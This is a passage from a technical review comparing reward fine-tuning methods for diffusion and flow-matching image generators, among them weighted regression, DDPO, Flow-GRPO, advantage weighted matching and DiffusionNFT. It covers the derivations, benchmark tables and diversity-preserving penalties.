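The velocity penalty worked as expected on small models. Fan and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 generator to produce images that compress to small files, varying the penalty weight α from 0 to 1. Larger values kept the model closer to the original but gave lower rewards. In the even-digit task at λ = 0.1, raising α from 0 to 0.8 increased variety with little loss of reward.

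The test on Stable Diffusion 3 used the prompt "a cat in the sky", with CLIP's image–text score as the reward. The diversity score is the average distance between CLIP's vectors for pairs of generated images. The test also included RAFT and ReFT, two other methods that train on a model's own samples.

| Method | CLIP score | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.69 | 4.78 |
| RAFT | 29.30 | 2.05 |
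| RAFT with velocity penalty | 30.88 | 2.81 |
| ReFT | 29.32 | 3.26 |
| ReFT with velocity penalty | 32.03 | 3.63 |
| ORW-CFM | 33.63 | 3.47 |
| ORW-CFM with velocity penalty | 35.46 | 4.21 |

Without the penalty, ORW-CFM lost 27% of the original diversity, and the images looked nearly identical. With it, the loss was 12%.

The penalty also raised the reward for all three methods, which is surprising because, in the ideal case, a penalty can only lower the reward that training reaches. The penalty may have kept the model in a region where the denoising loss still gave useful gradients, or the runs may have stopped at different stages. The scores are averages over only 64 images, apparently for this one prompt, and CLIP supplied both the reward and the diversity measure. The experiment is good evidence that the penalty can prevent an obvious collapse, but weak evidence about the size of the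 trade-off on ordinary prompts.

Fan and colleagues recommend starting with a small α and a fairly low temperature, then trying different values of α to get the desired balance. In their experience, the temperature mostly determines how fast the model changes, while α mostly determines where it ends up. This is consistent with the analysis of the ideal loop with a KL penalty.

### Rewarding a sample for its effect on the distribution

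A velocity penalty limits changes to the sampling process, even those that leave the finished images just as varied. Passaro and colleagues keep a velocity penalty and add a bonus for each image, based on how it affects the whole set of images for its prompt. The method uses only the bonus's value, so it doesn't need the gradient of the network that computes it.

Their main version compares images in the compressed representation in which Stable Diffusion works. The bonus for an image x is proportional to

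E[ ‖x − x′‖^1.75 ] − E[ ‖x − y‖^1.75 ]

where x′ is another image from the current model and y is an image from the original model. The first term favours images that differ from the model's other outputs, and the second favours images close to the original model's outputs. When the two distributions are the same, the terms cancel and every bonus is zero. The formula comes from differentiating the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the difference between two distributions, with respect to the model's distribution.

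A second version uses the Fréchet distance, the distance used in FID. A third rewards only dissimilarity between the model's own images, measured by DreamSim, a network trained to match human judgements of visual similarity.

The versions of the bonus preserve different things. In the two-type example, suppose the distance is 1 between types and 0 within a type, and the bonus is multiplied by 5. If the rounds are small enough not to overshoot, the MMD bonus on its own stops the loop when the better type has a 20% share, fairly close to the original 10%. The dissimilarity bonus stops it at 60%, because it favours equal shares whatever the original proportions were. The MMD and Fréchet versions therefore suit a developer who wants to keep the original model's habits, but they also keep its biases.

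Passaro and colleagues tested the bonuses on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with two rewards, the GenEval score and the accuracy of rendered text. They built on RAM, which trains on the model's own samples with the denoising loss but uses advantages as weights, so some weights are negative. They gave all runs for a task the same computing budget and trained every setting with three random seeds.

The team compared each method's first checkpoint to reach a given reward, because comparing final checkpoints would favour whichever method had learned least. For each of 256 prompts, they generated 64 images and measured diversity with DreamSim. They also measured drift (lower is better), which is the Fréchet distance from the original model's images for the same prompt. The table gives results at a GenEval score of 0.95 and a text accuracy of 0.96.

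| Method | GenEval drift | GenEval diversity | Text drift | Text diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 0.302 | – | 0.258 |
| RAM, weakest penalty | 132.9 | 0.163 | 219.1 | 0.128 |
| RAM, strongest penalty that reached the target | 113.2 | 0.184 | 136.8 | 0.192 |
| RAM with MMD bonus | 111.2 | 0.200 | 124.9 | 0.197 |
| RAM with Fréchet bonus | 111.0 | 0.199 | 121.5 | 0.213 |
| RAM with dissimilarity bonus | 114.6 | 0.218 | 136.1 | 0.224 |

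Strengthening the velocity penalty helped a lot on the text task and somewhat on GenEval, but only up to a point. The GenEval score peaked at 0.94 at strength 4. The limit is noisy, since on the text task all three seeds reached the target at strengths 4 and 5, but not all three did at strengths 3 and 6.

The bonuses improved on the best velocity penalty, most clearly in diversity. On GenEval, the differences in drift were within the variation between seeds. On the text task, the MMD and Fréchet bonuses reduced drift by about a tenth. At a GenEval score of 0.96, which RAM reached at only one penalty strength, the dissimilarity bonus gave 29% more diversity. The bonuses made each training step take 3% to 9% longer.

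Even the best result on GenEval lost 28% of the original diversity. The dissimilarity version was also trained with one part of DreamSim and evaluated with another, so its advantage may be smaller on an unrelated measure. A bigger limitation for preference training is that both rewards check specific facts about an image. A learned preference model has more errors to exploit, and these experiments don't test the bonuses with such a model. The theory also supports adding the bonuses to the reward before computing exponential weights, but the experiments don't cover this.

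### Slowly averaged copies

Many implementations keep a second copy of the network whose parameters θ_avg follow the trained parameters θ slowly:

θ_avg ← κ · θ_avg + (1 − κ) · θ

With κ = 0.99, the copy averages over roughly the last 100 updates. Passaro and colleagues use such a copy to generate the training images. This smooths out the effect of a few bad updates and stops the training data from changing abruptly, but the copy eventually takes on any lasting change in the model.

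The same is true when the averaged copy replaces the original model in the penalty. In the two-type example with λ = β = 1 and κ = 0.9 per round, a KL penalty toward the averaged copy means the share reaches 94% at about round 47 instead of round 5. A penalty toward the original model would have stopped it at 23%. An averaged reference therefore keeps training stable, but it preserves diversity only if training is short.

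The measurements by Passaro and colleagues are consistent with this. At a GenEval score of 0.95, diversity was 0.155 for Flow-GRPO, which has a KL penalty toward the original model. It was 0.109 for DiffusionNFT, which also learns from low-reward samples and stays close mainly to a lagged copy, and 0.095 for AWM, whose main experiments use an averaged reference. These are single checkpoints of methods that differ in many other ways, so the reference may not be the cause of the differences in diversity. Every version of RAM in the comparison generated images with a lagged copy, so the results also don't show how much the copy contributes.

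### Preserving the balance between kinds of image

Even reaching π* exactly can cause unwanted changes in the balance between kinds of image. Beyler and Bach give an example with two equally common clusters of points, one narrower than the other, both centred on a horizontal line. The reward is higher for points near the line, so the sensible change is to move the points in each cluster closer to it. The reward-tilted distribution does this, but it also shifts probability to the narrower cluster, because that cluster's points were closer to the line to begin with. The shift doesn't depend on how far apart the clusters are.

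A diffusion model settles an image's overall content at high noise, so they propose a heavier penalty there. This should preserve the original mix of content while letting the details improve. In the two-cluster example, a penalty that almost froze the model from t = 1 down to t = 0.5 left the balance between the clusters unchanged while the reward rose. Almost freezing it only down to t = 0.75 had little effect, because the clusters hadn't yet separated at that noise level.

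They also trained a generator of handwritten digits to make brighter images. With a uniform penalty, average brightness was 0.176, and 18.0% of the digits were zeros and 3.4% were ones. With a heavier penalty above t = 0.55, average brightness was 0.180, and 10.5% of the digits were zeros and 9.1% were ones.

Beyler and Bach's algorithm needs the gradient of the reward, unlike weighted regression. But one could apply the same idea to the velocity penalty in ORW-CFM-W2 by making α larger at high noise, which would be easy to try. This change suits rewards for appearance, such as sharpness or lighting. It would probably hurt when the reward concerns the number or position of objects, because the model has to change those at high noise.

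## Choosing between weighted regression and policy gradients

Weighted regression trains only on the finished image. The first policy gradient methods for diffusion models trained on the sampling steps that led to the image, and in 2023 they clearly beat weighted regression. By 2026 the fastest policy gradient methods had adopted the denoising loss that weighted regression uses. The main remaining difference is that a policy gradient can give a bad image a negative weight.

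### Denoising steps as actions

Denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), introduced by Black and colleagues, treats each step of the SDE sampler as a reinforcement-learning action. Given the prompt c, the time t and the noisy sample x_t, the sampler draws the next sample x_{t−Δ}. The probability of this action, p_θ(x_{t−Δ} | x_t, c), is given exactly by a Gaussian with mean m_θ and variance g_t²Δ. DDPO assigns a reward only to the finished image.

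Because a path's log-probability is a sum over its steps, the gradient of the average reward is

∇_θ E[ r(x_0, c) ] = E[ r(x_0, c) · Σ_t ∇_θ log p_θ( x_{t−Δ} | x_t, c ) ]

The average is over paths that the current model generates. Every step on the path to a high-reward image becomes more likely, whether or not it helped, and averaging over many paths separates the useful steps from the rest. The gradient estimate doesn't use the ELBO, so it is correct on average for the sampler in use. This is DDPO's main theoretical advantage over weighted regression. In practice, Black and colleagues replace the reward with the advantage A, which they compute using a running mean and standard deviation of the reward for each prompt. Subtracting the mean makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its average direction.

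The formula allows only one update per batch, because the second update would use images from an outdated model. To reuse a batch, DDPO multiplies each step's gradient by an importance ratio:

ρ_t = p_θ( x_{t−Δ} | x_t, c ) / p_old( x_{t−Δ} | x_t, c )

Here p_old belongs to the model that generated the batch. The correction works only while the two models are close, so DDPO borrows clipping from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. It maximises

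min( ρ_t · A, clip(ρ_t, 1 − δ, 1 + δ) · A )

The gradient becomes zero once the ratio exceeds 1 + δ for a good image or falls below 1 − δ for a bad one. Black and colleagues generated 256 images per round, made four updates on them, and set δ to 0.0001, which is very small compared with the values used in other reinforcement-learning tasks.

Clipping is a crude safeguard for Gaussian steps, as Ping, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-DPPO*, explain. Let d be the change in a step's mean since the batch was generated, and z the random noise that the sampler added. Then

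log ρ_t = z · d / ( g_t √Δ ) − ‖d‖² / ( 2 g_t² Δ )

The second term is the negative of the KL divergence between the old and new step, which is the quantity a developer wants to limit. The first term is random. If the KL divergence is 0.005, the log-ratio has a mean of −0.005 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so chance mostly determines which images the program clips. Ping and colleagues compute the KL divergence directly, without extra computation, and block only updates that would increase it beyond a limit. In their experiments, this gave higher rewards for a given distance from the old model and made it safer to reuse a batch.

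### Adding a KL penalty and group-relative advantages

DPOK, which another team developed at the same time as DDPO, adds a KL penalty toward the original model. For Gaussian steps with equal variance, the penalty at one step is

‖ m_θ − m_ref ‖² / ( 2 g_t² Δ )

Summing the KL penalty over the denoising steps penalises changes to the whole sampling path. Black and colleagues compared DDPO, without any KL penalty, with the published DPOK results on four prompts, such as "four wolves in the park". DDPO scored higher on all four after 20,000 reward queries, even though it trained one model for all the prompts and DPOK trained one for each. The two implementations differed in other ways, so this doesn't show that the penalty is harmful. On the wolves prompt, DDPO's score on a second, independent reward started falling within 25,000 queries, which is the kind of overoptimisation a penalty is meant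 to prevent.

Flow-GRPO extended policy-gradient training to flow-matching models in 2025. Since ODE steps have no usable probability, it switches to the SDE sampler with g_t = a√(t/(1 − t)), where a sets the amount of noise. It computes advantages with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from language-model training. For each prompt, it generates a group of images, subtracts the group's mean reward from each image's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It therefore doesn't have to track each prompt's average reward over time. It then trains the model with DDPO's clipped objective plus a KL penalty.

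### The comparisons of 2023 and 2024

Black and colleagues compared DDPO with their two versions of weighted regression, one with exponential weights and one with a best-10% threshold, on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The three rewards were small JPEG file size, large JPEG file size, and the score from an aesthetic predictor trained on 176,000 human ratings. File size is a useful test because captions almost never mention it, so a user can't simply ask for it in the prompt.

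DDPO reached higher rewards than both versions of weighted regression on all three tasks for the same number of reward queries. The version of DDPO with importance ratios did slightly better than the one with one update per batch. Comparing methods by reward queries is sensible when scoring takes a lot of time or compute, as it does with human raters or a large vision-language model.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective, because DDPO collected 256 images per round and weighted regression collected 10,000. With 50,000 reward queries, DDPO could refresh its sampling model about 195 times, while weighted regression could do so only five times.

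The team checked this by giving weighted regression smaller, more frequent rounds. This helped up to a point and then hurt, and weighted regression never caught up. But every round still had the same number of updates, so smaller rounds repeated each image far more often. With the main settings of 400 updates on batches of 128, training uses each image about five times in a round of 10,000 images, but would use each one about 51 times in a round of 1,000. The test doesn't cover small rounds with few updates, which is how DDPO ran. The exponential weights were also probably too weak, as explained earlier.

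DDPO's other experiments show both how flexible policy gradients are and how easily they exploit a reward. In one, the vision-language model LLaVA described each image, and the reward was the similarity between its description and the prompt. The prompts combined 45 animals with three activities, such as washing dishes. After training, images matched the prompts much better, even for animals and activities left out of training, but they also became more cartoon-like, which was unintended. When prompts specified a number of animals, the model learned to write something like the number into the picture instead of drawing that many animals. For example, one picture of eight turtles contained the text "sixx ttutttas".

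Zhang and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in 2024. They trained Stable Diffusion 2 on 1.5 million user prompts with ImageReward as the reward, and tested a DDPO-style policy gradient against four other methods, including ReFL and DRaFT, which use the reward model's gradient, and RAFT, which repeatedly trains on the current model's best images. Five raters judged each comparison on 400 prompts.

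| Method | ImageReward, user prompts | ImageReward, PartiPrompts | Rank with raters | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.17 | 0.41 | – | – |
| Policy gradient | 0.85 | 0.73 | 1 | 12.1 |
| Weighted regression | 0.44 | 0.62 | 2 | 33.8 |
| DRaFT | 0.82 | 0.63 | 3 | 8.4 |
| ReFL | 1.29 | 0.83 | 4 | 6.9 |
| RAFT | 0.34 | 0.50 | 5 | 5.5 (diverged) |

Weighted regression came second with raters despite its modest ImageReward score. It was also the slowest method, although its time includes generating the training images.

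The weighted regression always trained on images from the original model, weighted by rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Its target was therefore a fairly mild tilt of the original distribution, while the policy gradient could keep changing the model as long as the reward rose. So the experiment compares a conservative form of weighted regression with a more aggressive method. Being conservative probably helped the regression stay stable, since RAFT, which trained on its own latest images, diverged.

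The gap was wider when the original model rarely succeeded. In a second task, the prompts named two objects and the reward was an object detector's average confidence that both were present. For objects left out of training, the reward rose from 0.10 to 0.14 with weighted regression and to 0.23 with the policy gradient. This is expected when weighted regression can learn only from the original model's few successes.

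### What a step's probability measures

*Advantage Weighted Matching* (Xue, Ge and colleagues, 2026) changed how researchers understand these results. It proves that DDPO's step probability is equivalent to a denoising loss whose target is a noisy sample instead of a clean one.

Some algebra shows why. The mean m_θ of a step is a linear function of the predicted velocity v_θ, so the Gaussian log-probability is a squared error in the velocity. Write s = t − Δ for the time after the step, and take g_t² = 2t/(1 − t), the noise level that Xue and colleagues analyse. Then

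log p_θ( x_s | x_t, c ) = −Δ · ( (1 − t)/t ) · ‖ v_θ(x_t, t, c) − u_s ‖² + constant

u_s = ½ · ( (x_t − x_s)/Δ − x_t/(1 − t) )

The ordinary target, (x_t − x_0)/t, depends on the clean image x_0, while the target in DDPO, u_s, depends on x_s, a sample only slightly less noisy than x_t. Xue and colleagues prove that both targets have the same average at every x_t, ignoring the error from taking finite steps, so an ideal network would learn the same velocity from either.

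The noisy target has a larger variance, however. The theorem concerns the score, which is the gradient of the log-density of x_t and a rescaled version of the velocity. Using x_s instead of x_0 adds the following variance to each coordinate of the target:

κ(s, t) = (1 − t)² s² / ( t² · ( t² (1 − s)² − s² (1 − t)² ) )

The added variance is zero at s = 0 and grows without limit as s approaches t. At t = 0.5, it is 0.5 for s = 0.25 and 8.1 for s = 0.45, which is one step away from t in a 20-step sampler. In the earlier example, where x_0 is +1 or −1, the possible velocities at t = 0.5 and x_t = 0 are −2 and +2, with a variance of 4. The noisy target raises this variance to 12.1, about three times as much (at t = 0.5, scores and velocities have the same variance).

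The effect is larger for images. On CIFAR-10, at a noise level equivalent to t ≈ 0.83, Xue and colleagues measured a total target variance of 126 with clean targets and 95,759 with noisy ones. When they pretrained models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-64 with noisy targets, image quality improved much more slowly.

Smaller steps don't make DDPO's whole gradient arbitrarily noisy, though, because DDPO adds up many steps whose noise is independent, and the factor Δ shrinks each step's contribution. They mainly add computing time, since each step requires a pass through the network. The pretraining experiments involved no rewards, so they don't measure how much of DDPO's slowness comes from its targets.

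A second reason DDPO and Flow-GRPO learn slowly may be that they emphasise low noise levels. The factor (1 − t)/t in the formula is the ELBO's own weight on each noise level, which worked badly in the tests by Choi and colleagues. Flow-GRPO's steps have the same factor for any value of a.

Xue and colleagues extend the result to the full DDPO update. For images from the current model, and in the limit of small steps, the average gradient at each noise level is proportional to

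−∇_θ E[ A · ‖ v_θ(x_t, t, c) − (ε − x_0) ‖² ]

DDPO thus behaves, on average, like regression weighted by advantages. The proof assumes that states on the model's sampling paths have the same statistics as its finished images with noise added. This assumption holds for a perfectly trained network but can fail after fine-tuning.

### Advantage weighted matching

If the average update is a weighted denoising loss anyway, one can compute that loss directly, with clean targets. Advantage weighted matching (AWM) does this in four steps:

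1. Generate 24 images per prompt with any sampler, and keep only the finished images.
2. Score them, subtract the average reward for the prompt and divide by a standard deviation, computed over the whole batch, to get the advantages.
3. Add noise to each image at several noise levels and compute the denoising loss.
4. Update the network to reduce the average of advantage times loss, plus a penalty on the squared difference from a reference model's velocity.

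To reuse images from an older model, the method estimates the importance ratio as exp(L_old − L_θ), with the same noise in both losses. In tests of the method, generating images with a slowly averaged copy of the model and correcting with this ratio worked almost as well as generating them with the current model. ODE and SDE samplers gave similar rewards, so randomness during sampling doesn't seem necessary for exploration when different starting noises give different images.

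Steps 1 to 3 are the same as in weighted regression, but AWM's weights are linear in the advantage and can be negative. Exponential weights are always positive, so the model still learns to imitate bad images a little.

A rough calculation shows how much the signs can matter. Suppose that the current model generated the images, so that imitating all of them equally would leave it unchanged on average. Suppose also that rewards follow a bell curve, that an image's gradient depends linearly on its reward apart from random noise, and that λ is measured in standard deviations. To find an equally reliable update direction, exponential weights then need

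λ² · exp(1/λ²)

times as many images as advantages do. The factor is smallest at λ = 1, where it is e ≈ 2.7. At λ = 5 it is 26, because almost all of each weight goes into imitating the model's typical output, which adds noise without adding direction. This could explain part of DDPO's lead in 2023 without any reference to denoising steps. It says nothing about the stability of negative weights over many updates.

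Xue and colleagues compared AWM with Flow-GRPO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX. The last column gives the speed-up from earlier experiments that used Flow-GRPO's own sampler and guidance scale.

| Model and reward | Flow-GRPO | AWM | Speed-up | Speed-up with Flow-GRPO's sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 3.5, GenEval | 0.95 | 0.95 | 16.5 | 8.0 |
| SD 3.5, text accuracy | 0.89 in 416 GPU-hours | 0.92 in 22 | 19.1 | 23.6 (to 0.89) |
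| SD 3.5, PickScore | 23.01 in 956 | 23.11 in 28 | 34.7 | 10.5 |
| FLUX, text accuracy | 0.95 in 344 | 0.95 in 40 | 8.5 | – |
| FLUX, PickScore | 23.08 in 339 | 23.08 in 50 | 6.8 | – |

With longer training on Stable Diffusion 3.5, AWM reached 0.985 on GenEval, 0.96 on text accuracy and 24.03 on PickScore. The PickScore result took 992 GPU-hours, more than Flow-GRPO's whole run. The paper lists identical FLUX results for both sets of experiments, so the FLUX results can't show what the later settings contributed.

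### Where the speed-ups come from

The headline figure of 34.7 combines several changes. With the sampler and guidance held fixed, AWM was still 8 to 24 times as fast on Stable Diffusion 3.5. This is the best estimate of what the new objective contributed, but part of the speedup came from training on only four noise levels per image in these earlier experiments, which has nothing to do with target variance. If one training pass counts as three network evaluations because of the backward pass, then with a 20-step sampler and no guidance, generating an image and training on every step takes 80 evaluations. Generating it and training on four noise levels takes 32, which alone would make AWM 2.5 times as fast.

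The later settings roughly doubled the speed-up on GenEval and more than tripled it on PickScore. They used a better SDE sampler with 14 steps, no guidance, more weight on high noise, six noise levels per image, and a reference model that follows the trained one. All of these changed together, so we can't tell which ones mattered. Some of the speed-up may come from the moving reference model, which lets the trained model drift further and may have contributed to AWM's low diversity in the earlier comparison.

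Choi and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the loss, the likelihood estimate and the sampler by varying them on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They compared four losses. The plain loss is an ordinary policy gradient with an importance ratio. The proximal loss adds a KL penalty toward the model from the previous round. The regression loss fits the log of the importance ratio to a multiple of the advantage. The fourth is GRPO with clipping. They prove that the first three losses have the reward-tilted distribution as their ideal solution.

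| Loss | Likelihood estimate | Sampler | GenEval | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Denoising steps | SDE | 0.92 | 21.39 |
| Plain | Denoising steps | SDE with guidance | 0.95 | 22.48 |
| Plain | ELBO | SDE | 0.90 | 22.00 |
| Plain | ELBO | ODE | 0.96 | 22.77 |
| Proximal | ELBO | SDE | 0.96 | 23.25 |
| Proximal | ELBO | ODE | 0.96 | 22.85 |
| Regression | ELBO | SDE | 0.94 | 22.79 |
| Regression | ELBO | ODE | 0.96 | 22.97 |
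| GRPO | ELBO | ODE | 0.94 | 22.45 |

With the ELBO and the ODE sampler, the four losses gave final GenEval scores within 0.02 of each other. Clipping and dividing by the standard deviation did not visibly help. Estimating the ELBO from one noise level at a time worked about as well as averaging over all noise levels.

The sampler accounts for most of the time saved, although the paper's conclusion that the likelihood estimate matters most is true in one sense. Flow-GRPO took 1.24 times as much computing time to reach a GenEval score of 0.95 as the ELBO with the SDE sampler, and 4.68 times as much as the ELBO with the ODE sampler. Switching from the SDE to the ODE sampler therefore made training about 3.8 times as fast, which is close to the fourfold difference between 40 SDE steps and 10 ODE steps.

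The 1.24 figure probably understates how much the ELBO helps learning. Flow-GRPO used 10 guided steps per image, which took 20 network evaluations, while the unguided SDE sampler took 40. The ELBO version was slightly faster overall even though each of its images took about twice as much compute to generate. Choi and colleagues also report that the ELBO version needed far fewer prompts.

However, only one pair of runs in the table changes the estimate while keeping the same loss and sampler and using no guidance. In that pair, the run with denoising steps scored 0.92 on GenEval and the ELBO run scored 0.90. The ELBO run was also the only one that needed gradient clipping to stay stable. The evidence suggests that the ELBO matters mainly because it works with any sampler, so a developer can choose a fast one.

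Another advantage of the ODE sampler is that most developers use it after training. Sheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF*, show that the ODE and SDE versions of a fine-tuned model can produce different distributions, even if they agreed before training. They trained a model with DDPO and ImageReward at three noise levels. The reward rose from 0.32 to 0.91–1.03 with the SDE sampler, but only to 0.77–0.92 with the ODE sampler, so switching to the ODE sampler after training lost 13% to 24% of the improvement. The best ODE result came from training with 1.2 times the standard noise scale. Methods that use the ELBO can avoid the problem by generating their training images with the ODE sampler.

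Dropping classifier-free guidance halves the compute needed for sampling and removes the mismatch between guided images and the unguided network. Black and colleagues ran into this mismatch with weighted regression, where ordinary training on guided images worked for one round but made the model worse in further rounds. They suspected that each update left the guidance scale badly calibrated. The theorem on weighted losses supports this, because a network that learns to imitate guided images has already absorbed the guidance, and the next round applies it again. Black and colleagues solved the problem by computing the loss on the guided prediction. Training without guidance is simpler, and the finished model also needs less compute to use if its unguided images are good enough. It may slow the first rounds, since the unguided model starts from a much lower GenEval score.

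The savings from dropping guidance don't apply equally to every method. In the runs that used denoising steps, guidance raised the GenEval score from 0.92 to 0.95. Choi and colleagues didn't run their ELBO versions with guidance, so the experiment doesn't show how much guidance would have raised those scores, if at all.

Results also vary between teams. When Choi and colleagues ran AWM, it reached only 0.89 on GenEval and 0.80 on text accuracy, well below the 0.985 and 0.96 that Xue and colleagues report. The rerun used the published settings with an ODE sampler and lasted 200 rounds on GenEval and 100 on text. It may have been too short, or the result may depend on implementation details. Either way, developers may not reproduce the published speed-ups exactly.

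Neither team tested weighted regression with non-negative weights under the new conditions: fresh images in every round, one or two updates per round, a fast sampler and a velocity penalty. The direct evidence against it therefore still comes from experiments in 2023 and 2024, which used larger rounds or a fixed source of images. The later work shows the denoising loss itself wasn't the weakness.

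### Using the gradient of the reward

If the reward model is a neural network, its gradient tells a developer how to change every pixel to increase the score. Policy gradients and weighted regression ignore this information and use only the score. Reward backpropagation treats the finished image as a function of the starting noise and the parameters, and applies the chain rule:

∇_θ r(x_0, c) = ( ∂x_0/∂θ )ᵀ · ∇_{x_0} r(x_0, c)

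ReFL, introduced with ImageReward, avoids differentiating through the whole sampler by predicting the clean image from a noisy one in a single step. DRaFT differentiates through the real sampling steps, which takes a lot of memory, so it recomputes intermediate results as needed and can differentiate through only the last few steps. A later method, Adjoint Matching, uses a technique from control theory to compute the gradients with less memory. Beyler and Bach's 2026 method, discussed earlier for its penalties that preserve the balance between kinds of image, builds on Adjoint Matching.

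The gradient makes training faster: in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, ReFL took 6.9 hours and DRaFT 8.4, compared with 12.1 for the policy gradient. But raters ranked both below weighted regression, even though ReFL's ImageReward score was nearly three times as high. Both methods tended to produce overly detailed images with high-frequency noise. Zhang and colleagues suggest that direct access to the gradient makes it easier to exploit the reward model's errors. This is plausible, since small changes to many pixels can raise a network's score without improving the picture. But ReFL also pushed the reward much higher than the other methods did, which could also explain the result, and the comparison wasn't made at equal reward.

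Backpropagation also can't use rewards that have no gradient, such as a GenEval check, a count of correctly rendered letters or a person's verdict. Xue and colleagues mention another drawback for models that work in a compressed representation, where the gradient has to pass through the decoder that produces the pixels.

### Matching the method to the problem

Weighted regression is the natural choice when the images already exist, whatever their source, or when rewards are too slow or expensive to compute in every round. If the images come from a fixed source, training moves the model toward a known distribution, so a long run is less risky.

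A policy gradient that uses the denoising loss is the better choice when the developer can generate and score new images cheaply, wants the largest improvement and can monitor the run closely. It's also better when the original model rarely succeeds, because each round can build on the last. A developer who already has weighted regression running needs few changes to try the policy gradient, since the sampler, the noising procedure and the loss stay the same.

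DDPO and Flow-GRPO are harder to justify for a new image project because they tie training to a slow sampler and require storing the whole sampling path. They still make sense when the deployed sampler is random, or when the developer wants an exact limit on how much each step can change.

Reward backpropagation suits short training runs with a differentiable reward that takes little compute and is hard to exploit. Because it can raise the reward quickly, the developer should evaluate checkpoints often with people or a different reward model, and stop when those evaluations start to diverge from the training reward.

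## Learning from low-reward samples

Weighted regression makes poor use of low-reward images. In a group of four images with rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3, exponential weights at λ = 1 give the two worst images 12% of the total weight, although generating and scoring them took half the computing time. That weight only trains the model to imitate them.

With unlimited data, this waste wouldn't matter. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, give each image a rating r̃ between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability that the image is good. Let v_good and v_bad be the velocities that an ideal network would learn from the good and the bad images for a prompt. Let R(x_t) be the average rating of the clean images that could have produced the noisy sample x_t. The velocity of the model that generated the images is then a mixture:

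v_old = R(x_t) · v_good + (1 − R(x_t)) · v_bad

Moving toward v_good is therefore the same as moving away from v_bad, and good images alone would be enough to estimate the direction if there were many of them. With 24 images per prompt, including the bad ones makes the estimate less noisy. By the rough calculation in the previous section, exponential weights need at least 2.7 times as many images as signed advantages to estimate the direction equally reliably.

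### Why negative weights are unsafe

The obvious way to use bad images is to give them negative weights, so that training raises their loss. To see the problem, take the loss at a single noisy sample x_t. Ma, Gao and colleagues expand the weighted squared error as

J(v) = w̄ · ‖v‖² − 2 v · E[ w · u | x_t ] + constant

Here u is the target velocity, and w̄ = E[ w | x_t ] is the average weight of the clean samples that could have produced x_t. If w̄ is positive, J is bowl-shaped, with its minimum at the weighted average velocity. If w̄ is zero, J is normally linear, and if w̄ is negative, J is an upside-down bowl. Neither shape has a minimum, so the loss can keep falling as the predicted velocity grows without limit.

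This happens even in the earlier one-dimensional example, where the model generates +1 or −1 with equal probability and the rewards are 1 and 0. Suppose the weights are the advantages, +0.5 and −0.5. At t = 0.5 and x_t = 0, both clean values are equally likely, so w̄ = 0 and the loss is J(v) = 2v. Lowering v correctly moves the sample toward +1, but the loss has no minimum. At x_t = −0.5, the clean value is probably −1 and w̄ is about −0.38. Gradient descent again starts in the right direction, but the gradient now grows as v moves.

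Normalising the weights to average 1 doesn't solve the problem. At low noise, x_t nearly determines the clean image it came from, so w̄ is close to that image's own weight. If any kind of image has a negative weight, the loss still has no minimum at some noisy samples.

A penalty on changes in velocity, like the one in AWM, can restore the minimum. With strength α, it changes the coefficient of ‖v‖² from w̄ to w̄ + α, so the loss has a minimum wherever α > −w̄. Short training runs and small updates also help, because training ends long before the velocity becomes extreme.

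Ma, Gao and colleagues limit the negative weights instead. They fine-tuned a diffusion model for DNA sequences to increase predicted gene activity. The score was 6.52 with exponential weights and 6.54 with linear weights whose negative values were set to zero. Lowering the limit on the linear weights from zero to −0.1 raised the score to 6.95, and lowering it to −0.3 raised the score to 7.45. At −0.5, the score fell to 5.62 and its reported uncertainty rose from 0.03 to 1.13.

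In a one-dimensional test with two reward peaks, the model started near the lower one. No non-negative weighting brought it to the higher peak in every trial, and linear weights never brought it there. With weights down to −0.3, the model escaped the lower peak. Negative weights can help a model find outputs it rarely produces, but the useful range is narrow.

The team also proves that the target defined by signed weights has an average reward at least as high as the old model's. This guarantee is limited because the target can assign negative probability to some samples, and no generator can produce such a distribution.

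### DiffusionNFT

DiffusionNFT, where NFT stands for negative-aware fine-tuning, keeps its weights non-negative and changes what the network has to fit. It first converts each reward r into a rating:

r̃ = ½ + ½ · clip( (r − r̄) / S, −1, 1 )

Here r̄ is the average reward for the prompt, and S is a scale such as the standard deviation of all rewards. An image whose reward equals r̄ gets 0.5.

The method then defines two mixtures of the trained velocity v_θ and the old velocity v_old, with a positive mixing constant β:

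v₊ = v_old + β · ( v_θ − v_old )

v₋ = v_old − β · ( v_θ − v_old )

The loss fits both mixtures to the same target velocity u:

r̃ · ‖v₊ − u‖² + (1 − r̃) · ‖v₋ − u‖²

For a good image, the first term dominates and v_θ moves toward u. For a bad image, the second term dominates and v₋ moves toward u. This moves v_θ away from u, because v₋ and v_θ move in opposite directions.

Suppose v_old = 0, u = 1 and β = 1, so that v₊ = v_θ and v₋ = −v_θ. For an image with a rating of 0.8, the loss is

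0.8 · (v_θ − 1)² + 0.2 · (−v_θ − 1)² = (v_θ − 0.6)² + 0.64

The best prediction is 0.6. It is −0.6 for a rating of 0.2. For a rating of 0.5 it is 0, which leaves the model unchanged. Weighted regression on the same single image would predict 1 for any positive weight, and with a negative weight the loss would have no minimum.

Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DiffusionART*, show that the same algebra works in general. Apart from a constant, the two-part loss equals β² times the squared distance between v_θ and a single target:

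v_old + ( (2r̃ − 1) / β ) · ( u − v_old )

The coefficient of ‖v_θ‖² is β² for every image, whatever its rating, so the loss always has a minimum. The rating determines only the target's distance and direction from v_old.

Zheng and colleagues prove that an ideal network would learn

v* = v_old + (2/β) · Δ, where Δ = R(x_t) · ( v_good − v_old )

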